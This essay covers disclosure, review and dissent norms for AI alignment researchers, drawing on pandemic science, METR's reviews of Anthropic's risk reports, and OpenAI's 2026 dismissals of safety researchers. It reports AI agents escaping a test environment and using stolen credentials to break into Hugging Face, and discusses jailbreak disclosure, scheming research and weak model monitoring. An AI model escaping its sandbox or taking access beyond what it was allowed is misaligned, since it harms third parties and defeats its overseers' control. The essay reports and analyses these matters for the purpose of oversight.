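Computer security researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Some companies did nothing for years when told privately about flaws, but when researchers published at once, criminals could attack before anyone had a fix. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed delay. Project Zero, a team at Google, normally gives companies 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install the fix if the company produces one in time. The deadline limits how long the finder has to trust the company.

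In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected company, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. The cryptography announcement was similar, but it had neither a product nor a deadline. A fixed 90-day deadline would make little sense for cryptography that organizations need years to replace, but a fixed date for review would still make sense.

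Even a careful announcement can help attackers by telling them where to look. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He met secretly with the main software makers, who released their repairs together on 8 July, and he asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it in August. Somebody worked it out anyway, and the details were online within two weeks, but the plan still succeeded because the repairs were released first.

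These rules apply to a researcher who has found a way to make a widely used AI model ignore its safety training. Criminals could use the technique, and the model's developer can probably block it. Since many people search for such techniques, someone else may find it within months. The researcher should tell the developer and the government institute, agree with them on a publication date, and publish the details after that date. In the meantime, the researcher can usually reveal that the problem exists and how often the technique works.

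The rules fit much less well if the technique works on models that anyone can download. The developer can repair the next version, but it can't recall the copies people already have, so a 90-day deadline might expire with nothing fixed. The researcher could then publish measurements and possible defences, and share the details of the technique only with people building those defences.

### Secrecy that protects a reputation

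Institutions seldom admit that embarrassment is their reason for secrecy, so a researcher has to infer the reason from their behavior. One test is to remove the dangerous details and ask to publish the rest. A company worried about misuse should usually agree to release the number of failed tests, or at least to show them to an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses both, misuse is probably not its main concern. The British government, for example, was late in publishing contracts for protective equipment, although no attacker could have used the prices in them.

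It also helps to compare how an institution treats welcome and unwelcome findings. In 2026 the CDC blocked a study by its own scientists that found benefits from COVID vaccines. HealthDay's *CDC report on COVID vaccine blocked from publication* gives the government's explanation that editors had concerns about the observational method. Anonymous sources said the study had already passed the agency's scientific review. CIDRAP's *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy* quotes Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, who called the decision "cherry picking". Observational studies have real weaknesses, so the government's explanation could be sincere, but it would be hard to believe if the agency kept publishing studies that used the same method and didn't contradict its leaders.

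Rules written before anyone knows the results are more trustworthy for the same reason. Staff also need to know whom they may tell about a problem, a question that came up when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

The cryptography case passes most of these tests. The discoveries made the companies' models look powerful, so the companies had a commercial reason to advertise them and little reason to hide them out of embarrassment. The exception is the companies' refusal to publish "exact discovery timelines". Those dates might help a rival government estimate what the models can do. They would also show whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly, which outsiders currently can't check. Britain's cybersecurity agency could examine the dates in private and publish only the number of days between each discovery and the report to the government.

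## Setting the norm on outside review

One form of review is for an outsider to check evidence in private, as Britain's cybersecurity agency could. Alignment researchers encounter several other forms, and the problems each can catch depend mostly on what the reviewers are allowed to see.

| Kind of review | What reviewers see | What they can catch | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal peer review | The manuscript, and sometimes code or data | Weak reasoning, missing comparisons, overstated conclusions | Faulty or invented data |
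| Review inside an organization | Unfinished work and internal records | Mistakes and dangerous details before release | Errors that all the staff share, or that would embarrass the employer |
| Public comment | Whatever the author posts | Errors in any specialty that a reader happens to know | Papers nobody bothers to read, and facts the author left out |
| Outside audit | Records, systems and staff, within agreed terms | Gaps between what an organization claims and what it does | Anything outside the agreed terms |

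### The Surgisphere papers

On 22 May 2020 the *Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospital patients with COVID-19. According to FDAnews' *Lancet, NEJM Retract COVID-19 Studies for Suspect Data*, 14,888 of them had taken hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. About 18% of the patients on hydroxychloroquine alone had died, compared with 9% of those on neither drug. Within days, the WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a major trial. According to Research Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues*, the WHO restarted it on 3 June.

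The records came from Surgisphere, a small company in Illinois whose founder co-wrote the study. TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset* describes an open letter in which more than 180 scientists and statisticians questioned where the data had come from. Readers doubted that such a small company could have collected detailed records from 671 hospitals so quickly. Some of the numbers were also impossible. The paper reported 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded 67.

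The other authors then asked independent reviewers to examine the database. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explained in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing client agreements, and that the reviewers withdrew. The three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, thirteen days after it appeared. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper on blood pressure drugs that it had published on 1 May and that relied on Surgisphere's data. In that retraction, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) admitted that not all the authors had been given access to the raw data.

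Two of the world's leading medical journals had therefore sent papers to expert reviewers without establishing that the authors could check their own evidence. The reviewers were judging manuscripts, and a manuscript can be well argued even when its data are bad. In September 2020 the *Lancet* began requiring more than one author to have seen and verified the data. Public comment did much better here, but it was helped by the widespread debate over hydroxychloroquine. The same fault in a paper that drew less attention might have gone uncorrected for years.

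People with real data were less easily misled. After the *Lancet* paper appeared, Britain's drug regulator asked the researchers running the RECOVERY trial, which was testing hydroxychloroquine, to check on their patients. The trial's independent monitoring committee reviewed the deaths so far and advised them to continue. They eventually found that 27.0% of patients given the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The retracted paper was right that the drug didn't help, but its data provided no evidence for that.

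### The dexamethasone result

The RECOVERY trial's most important finding changed treatment before any journal had published it. The researchers had randomly assigned 2,104 patients in British hospitals to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care. They announced the result in a press release on 16 June 2020, and Britain's chief medical officers told hospitals about it the same day. They posted the full paper as a preprint, before peer review, on 22 June. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a reviewed version on 17 July.

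Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those not given it, so the drug saved about one life for every eight such patients treated. Among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. Patients who needed neither died slightly more often on the drug (17.8% compared with 14.0%), though this may have been chance.

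The surgeon Atul Gawande complained that after so many retractions it was unacceptable to announce results by press release without a paper. He had a point, because doctors needed to know which patients the drug might harm, and for six days they had only a summary. But there were about 150,000 recorded COVID-19 deaths worldwide in the month between the announcement and the journal's version. Doctors had also used dexamethasone for decades and knew its side effects.

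The trial had also been subject to outside checks. An ethics committee had approved the protocol before the first patient joined, the researchers could not choose who got the drug, and an independent committee watched the results as they came in. These checks deal with the faults that are hardest to see in a finished manuscript. In September a WHO group pooled seven trials of steroids in critically ill patients, including RECOVERY, and confirmed the benefit.

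### How far reviewers agree

Peer review has been tested more directly at AI conferences than in most fields, because the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, have twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence did this with 166 submissions, and the committees disagreed about 43 of them. One committee rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about 77%, since the conference took fewer than a quarter of submissions, so the actual decisions were only a little better than chance.

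The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and the other would have rejected about half of the papers that one accepted. It is mildly encouraging that consistency had not fallen even though the conference had grown enormously.

Cortes and Lawrence later traced what happened to the 2014 submissions. Reviewers' scores had no relation to how often accepted papers were later cited, but some relation to how often rejected papers were. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at picking out excellent ones. Spotting poor papers is the more useful skill for someone deciding what to believe.

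Two committees can agree, however, and still miss the same mistake. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested how well reviewers catch mistakes by sending about 600 of the *BMJ*'s reviewers a paper to which they had added nine major errors. On average the reviewers found 2.58, or 29%. If two reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about half (1 − 0.71²). Real pairs will find fewer, because some errors are hard for everybody to find.

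In 2025 the organizers of ICLR, another large AI conference, tried to improve reviews by having a language model comment on about 20,000 randomly chosen ones, pointing out vague or mistaken remarks. About 27% of the reviewers who received these comments revised their reviews. The revisions made the reviews clearer, but the experiment did not test whether reviewers caught more errors.

### The dispute over AI safety's insularity

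Many alignment researchers skip peer review and post their work on their own websites or on forums such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field escaped the slowness of universities but also gave up much of their scrutiny. A small group of people fund, train and employ one another, often in the same few buildings, and can mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Transformer is itself part of this world, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the field's largest donors.

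The article has some evidence of the harm this does. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering methods the field already has. Other researchers compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did. Neither example proves that peer review would have helped, but outside reviewers are the most likely to point out that something has been done before.

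Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that some researchers don't write papers at all, because somebody who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for "standing around writing". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

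Hobbhahn's argument is strong for some kinds of work. A test of how a particular model behaves may be of little use once the developer has replaced that model. But authors can post a paper first and submit it to a conference afterwards, as most machine learning researchers do, so review takes effort but doesn't delay publication. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in conventional venues, their answers included two reasons that short timelines don't explain: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and they didn't know how to write such papers. They also said that nobody wanted to write them.

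Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford, argued that forum votes and comments cannot replace peer review. He said that commenters are often not experts, and that authors need not take them seriously because they can't stop publication. If an argument runs to six replies without a resolution, the post stays up and nobody reads the argument. Cohen also described how a doubtful claim becomes accepted. A post offers an intuition in its favour, and readers say it is worth looking into. Others hear this so often that they begin to find the claim plausible, and soon researchers are building on it, although nobody has defended it properly. His example was the belief that an AI system trained only to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He thought this was false and knew of no peer-reviewed paper that argued for it.

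Cohen argued that researchers should read unreviewed ideas and turn the good ones into papers, while officials and donors, who can't check technical work themselves, should rely on what has passed review. One objection is that the study of AI risk would never have begun if people had only listened to reviewed work. Cohen answered that investigating a claim is different from accepting it. When researchers said that ordinary reviewers would never understand, he replied that his own argument about human extinction under certain conditions had passed review.

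Cohen relied heavily on the fact that almost every academic discipline uses peer review. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, since a discipline can keep a mediocre system because, as Yudkowsky argued, nobody can abandon it alone. Given the NeurIPS results, a single acceptance is also weak evidence of a paper's quality. Cohen's advice to officials still holds, because they need some filter, and one that is good at removing poor papers is better for them than a vote among people who largely share the author's assumptions. An alignment researcher who can read the paper has much less need for that filter.

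Fast publication had a mixed record in the pandemic. In April 2020 a team led from Stanford posted a preprint estimating that 50 to 85 times as many people in Santa Clara County had caught the virus as official counts showed. They had tested 3,330 people for antibodies and found 50 positives. Statisticians pointed out that, on the team's own figures, as many as 1.7% of uninfected people might test positive by mistake, which would produce about 57 positives with no infections. The team posted a revised version with a much wider range of uncertainty within two weeks. Public comment had worked very fast, but newspapers around the world had already reported the original figure.

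Such cases may be the exception. Liam Brierley and colleagues compared preprints from the first months of the pandemic with their published versions and found that conclusions changed noticeably in about 17% of the COVID-19 papers, usually without altering the main message. Their sample left out preprints that no journal accepted, which were probably worse.

Review inside a company can be slow without being rigorous. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Both were anonymous, and the rules may have changed since. If they are right, readers should discount the company's reassuring papers,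 because some unfavorable findings may be missing from the published record.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2025 a different kind of review has emerged, in which outsiders judge a company's argument that its models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting against people's intentions in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's reviewers saw unredacted drafts, received written answers and interviewed staff for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

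Outside reviewers can catch a lot just by reading carefully. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about whether a model could automate research. The reviewers also thought the survey was too small, and its questions too crude, to provide much evidence about the risk. With only Anthropic's evidence, they would probably have rejected its conclusion that the risk was very low, but they accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

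That August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, noted that the company had raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company had also discovered an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could have found the gap by reading an earlier report, because the company didn't know about it, but someone testing the filters might have.

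In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

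The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

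Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced much deeper access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees would work in its offices with access similar to that of its own staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it could still require them to remove some sensitive details.

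The first results came in November and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence that were missing. The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

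The reviewers with the most access could show readers much less of their evidence than the reviewers with the least access, who published everything they wrote. Deeper access improves METR's judgement, but readers who can't see the evidence have to defer to METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement only if METR is independent.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and, most seriously, no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which counts in its favor. But it agreed with the company's overall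 conclusion in May, October and November, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it said that a model was too dangerous to use.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent auditor would have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant, by contrast, can check a company's books against settled rules. An auditor of AI systems today can confirm that a company did what it promised, but beyond that can offer only expert opinion. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public, so that many researchers can debate it and develop better methods. She is right about evidence on whether models are misaligned, little of which would help a competitor, but it is less clear that companies should publish details of how they train their models.

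In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law, signed in July, as the first state law to require large developers of advanced AI to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. A legal requirement addresses Gyges's complaint that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, but an annual audit is slow for a field where a model may be obsolete within months. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, AI will be able to replace the best human researchers before the first audit takes place.

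### When a delay pays for itself

A researcher deciding whether to wait for review can compare what the delay costs with what the review is likely to prevent. Suppose a result has a 20% chance of containing a serious error and review would catch half of such errors. Waiting then has a 10% chance of preventing the harm (0.2 × 0.5). If the review takes four months, the delay pays only when

0.1 × (cost of the error) > 4 × (cost of a month's delay),

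which means that the error would have to cost more than 40 times as much as a month's delay.

A quick, early review by the right people can provide most of the value of a full one. Suppose two critical specialists could read the draft in three weeks, or about 0.75 months, and would catch a third of serious errors. Their review would be worthwhile once a serious error would do a little over 11 times as much harm as a month's delay. Continuing to the full four-month review would take another 3.25 months and catch only another sixth of serious errors, so the extra time would be worthwhile only if an error would do about 98 times as much harm as a month's delay.

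These figures are invented, and they assume that nobody would find the error after publication. If readers would catch it within days, as they did in Santa Clara, waiting prevents less harm and the threshold rises. The threshold falls if people will act on the result immediately and can't undo their actions.

On the same figures, a reader's confidence that a paper is sound should rise from 80% to about 89% (0.8/0.9) after it passes review, if review passes every sound paper and stops half of the faulty ones. That gain is worthwhile, but one in nine of the papers that pass would still contain a serious error.

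Claims that a system is safe enough to release should usually wait for outside review, because people will rely on them immediately and the harm could be very large if they are wrong. The same applies to a proposed safety method that a company is about to adopt in place of a proven one. Results that rest on private data should wait until someone outside the team has examined the data, even if the manuscript looks good and a journal has approved it. The rules on secrecy cover details that would help an attacker.

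Posting a warning before outside review makes more sense than waiting, particularly if others can repeat the test in an afternoon. A researcher who finds that a common method for monitoring AI models misses most of the bad behaviour it is meant to detect should tell the developers, then post the code and results, marked as unreviewed and without any recipe for evading the monitor. A wrong finding would waste a few days of other researchers' time, while every month of silence about a correct one leaves companies relying on a broken safeguard. Posting before review also makes more sense for failed experiments and for measurements of models that will soon be replaced.

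Researchers who post a paper first still have reason to submit it to a journal or conference. They can do so the same week, preferably to reviewers who have never worked with the team and don't share its view of how soon advanced AI will arrive.

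## Setting the norm on hierarchy and dissent

Outside reviewers mostly see what an organization's managers let its staff show them. Those managers also decide which projects go ahead, when a product is ready and whose objections count. Researchers who work for them must decide how far to obey and what to do when an order looks wrong.

### What a chain of command provides

In a chain of command, each person answers to someone above them, and the person at the top can decide for everyone. This saves time because one person can end an argument. Kate Bingham, for example, reported directly to the prime minister when she ran Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, so she had fewer people to persuade. A chain of command also gets everyone working on the same plan, including people who preferred another. It also makes someone responsible for the result, so investigators know whom to question.

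A chain of command fails when bad news doesn't reach the top. People who report a problem may get the blame for it, so they soften the news or wait. To use invented figures, if a warning has to pass through four managers who each pass on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 41% will reach the top (0.8⁴). A second route that bypasses the managers and works half the time would raise this to about 70%.

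A chain of command can also spread one mistake to every team. Suppose ten teams each choose their own safety test, and each has a 10% chance of picking a useless one. On average, one team will be unprotected. If one manager with the same chance of error chooses for all ten, the average is the same, but there is a 10% chance that every team is unprotected, with no better test in use to reveal the mistake.

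### Britain's decisions at the top

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024) found that, in preparing for a pandemic, ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge what they heard. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and their advice often suffered from groupthink, in which members of a close group stop questioning their shared assumptions. The main assumption, that the next pandemic would be influenza, shaped the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, and its stockpile of protective equipment.

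Groupthink is hard to prove afterwards, because a committee that agrees for good reasons looks much the same. But Hallett recommended a remedy that doesn't depend on proving groupthink: "red teams" of outsiders to find faults in the government's plans. They would help only if officials had to answer them, since those in charge can ignore a red team as easily as they ignore their own staff.

Her second report, published in November 2025, covered the governments' decisions. Clinical Services Journal's *"Too little, too late", says Covid Inquiry* reports that the verdict in its title applied to all four of Britain's governments. Hallett accepted that politicians faced extreme pressure and often had no good option. She also found that lockdowns had saved lives, but had become inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were slow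 too because they had relied too heavily on the government in London to lead.

The report described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of the British government, where the loudest people prevailed and others, particularly women, were often ignored. Hallett found that Dominic Cummings contributed to the fear and distrust in Downing Street. He had been quicker than many colleagues to accept outside warnings about the virus, but he made it harder for the people around him to speak up.

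The report's most quoted figure is a modelling estimate that locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. A study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London gives about the same figure, with an earlier lockdown reducing modelled deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400).

Critics say such models give the lockdown too much credit, because people had already begun to avoid one another, especially after the government advised them to on 16 March. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and inferred that infections had probably started falling before the lockdown began.

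The estimate allows for some of this. If infections had doubled every three and a half days, they would have grown fourfold in that week, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 75% of the deaths. The estimated 48% reduction implies that they grew only 1.9-fold (1/0.52). If they actually grew only 1.3-fold, the earlier lockdown would have prevented about 11,000 deaths. Some of the people it saved might have died in a later wave, before they could get a vaccine. The true number may therefore be well below 23,000, but the week's delay probably still caused many deaths.

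The scientists advising ministers through SAGE also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, so following their advice sooner would not have corrected the error.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans measured hierarchy in research teams. They used 89,575 reports by scientists of their contributions to published papers to separate people who had directed the research from those who had supported it, then calculated the share of each team that had led. A team of ten with two leaders scores 0.2 and is hierarchical, while one with six scores 0.6 and is much flatter. Most papers don't list who did what, so they used a model to estimate the score for about 16.4 million more papers.

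Hierarchical teams' work was less novel than that of flat teams and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers gained more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. Leaders of these teams published more, and the people under them published less. The same scientist, working on the same topic, was more likely to produce disruptive work in a flat team, so original people's preference for flat teams does not fully explain the pattern.

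The study can't show how teams should be organized in an emergency. Scientists weren't randomly assigned to teams, and they may choose flat teams for bold projects and hierarchical ones for safe projects. More importantly, emergencies often don't require novelty. The RECOVERY trial saved many lives by testing an old drug in a large, tightly organized study.

Mountaineering is closer to an emergency. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky (2015) analysed 5,104 Himalayan expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. Neither pattern appeared among solo climbers, which suggests that group behaviour caused them. In a separate experiment, expert climbers expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better but share less information. The study measured national values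 instead of who gave orders on the mountain, so it is only indirect evidence about command.

Both studies fit the idea that hierarchy helps people carry out a plan but makes it harder to find out that the plan is wrong. An AI company could therefore reasonably let one manager run a model's release while giving several people the right to stop it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

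Some of OpenAI's own staff had also complained. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures.

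In this case the two warnings reached the executives unfiltered and changed nothing, so a better reporting route would not have helped. We don't know how many other warnings the executives received, or how many of those proved groundless, but these two were specific, and monitoring costs much less than a break-in.

OpenAI brought in METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the first statement from OpenAI, in which the company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

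The three researchers denied this in an open letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The Associated Press described both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak said the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR but had given no details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

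OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Later reports added detail without settling the dispute. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company had reason to be nervous, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never gave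 OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked the company to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to maintain a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Constantin notes that they complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

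The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Someone hiding a leak would use disappearing messages, but so would many people who value privacy, and the setting also erased messages that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI is entitled to protect its designs even from people with good motives. But it has not publicly described what the researchers shared, so outsiders have almost no way to check the accusation. The company could let an independent lawyer examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion.

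Even a justified dismissal can discourage other staff from reporting dangers if nobody explains it. Suppose ten employees notice the same danger and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 97%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%. OpenAI could limit this damage by telling its staff exactly what they may say to METR.

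### Whether alignment researchers trusted AI companies too much

Before the dismissals became public, Richard Ngo had argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers were too reluctant to challenge the companies they worked for. His main examples were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and he had worked at the first two.

Ngo argues that researchers who joined these companies to make AI safer ended up making it more powerful. Several of them developed a way of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Others helped build larger models because they thought safety research needed them. According to Ngo, supporters can make almost any project look helpful if they get to choose what to assume would have happened without it.

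Ngo gives the example of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could make AI improve suddenly once developers learn to use it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress now would reduce this danger. Ngo accepted the argument until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had not been honest about his motives, and that he himself had avoided considering this possibility.

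Fear made such arguments harder to correct. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Paul Christiano from the time Christiano worked there, and says he did no better. Ngo once downvoted a forum post criticizing AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He now wants researchers to say publicly which beliefs their choices depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false.

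One commenter replied that people get almost no credit for harm they choose not to do. In early 2023, the commenter's research group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable and decided not to pursue or publish them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The commenter also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became well known partly because he had joined OpenAI before leaving in protest. Someone who refused to join would have had a much smaller audience.

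Another commenter thought this made the choice sound harder than it was, since nobody should want a few million dollars for speeding up their own death. The first commenter answered that few people see the choice that way. Their beliefs gradually change until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and being intelligent only helps them find better excuses. The commenter concluded that changing what the field rewards would be safer than relying on sacrifice. Ngo agreed with much of this, but thought a few leaders with high standards would make it easier for others to follow.

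Other readers of Ngo's series asked what the alternative had been. Making AI more capable may have been easier than making it safe, and other companies might have built the same systems with less concern for safety. Ngo admits he can't reliably judge whether faster progress has been bad for the world. He also withdrew an accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after seeing more evidence.

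These objections weaken the claim that researchers should have stayed away from AI companies, but not Ngo's point about silence. People whose income and reputation depend on a company are badly placed to judge its reasons for moving fast. If none of them criticizes it publicly, that is only weak evidence that they have nothing to criticize.

### Legal protection for dissent

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage,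 in a single incident.

The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its own officers and directors. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

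SB 53 limits its protection to employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR, so it may not protect the kind of communication at issue in the OpenAI case. An older California law protects employees who report suspected violations of any law to a government agency, but many dangerous decisions about AI break no law.

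The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further in some cases. It can protect people who go public about a breach of EU law if the authorities failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

In 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees proposed a broader channel in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. A promise to do this would cover evaluators and dangers that involve no illegal conduct, but employees would have to trust the company to keep it.

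### Following, objecting and reporting

Researchers can follow most orders they disagree with. If a manager ends a promising project, chooses a clumsy format for test results or delays a paper, the loss is usually small or reversible, so the researcher should do the work properly and say openly that they disagree.

Researchers should refuse to falsify results, mislead an evaluator or regulator, or switch off a safeguard whose failure could do serious and irreversible harm. Refusing is a smaller step than reporting the matter outside the organization, because the researcher reveals nothing and the manager can still ask somebody else, so one mistaken researcher doesn't decide for everyone.

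For orders between these extremes, the right response depends on the danger and on the harm each way of objecting would do. Suppose a manager wants to test a new model without the usual monitoring. After giving the manager's judgement its proper weight, a researcher sees a 10% chance of an incident that would do 100 units of harm, and thinks a warning would have a 50% chance of preventing it. The warning would then prevent 5 units of harm on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 100). An email to the manager does almost no harm. Going to the board might do 1 unit of harm and telling a regulator 3, so both are worthwhile if the email fails. Publishing might do 20 units of harm by revealing details that other people could misuse, so it makes sense only if the chance of an incident is above 40%.

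These figures are invented, but they show why a researcher can object inside the company on fairly weak evidence and needs much stronger evidence to go public. An internal objection should leave a record that somebody else could judge later:

1. Write down the order, what could go wrong, how likely it is and by when.
2. Say what evidence would remove the objection.
3. Ask for a decision, with reasons, by a date that leaves time to act.
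4. If the answer is inadequate, take the same document to the safety committee and then to the board.

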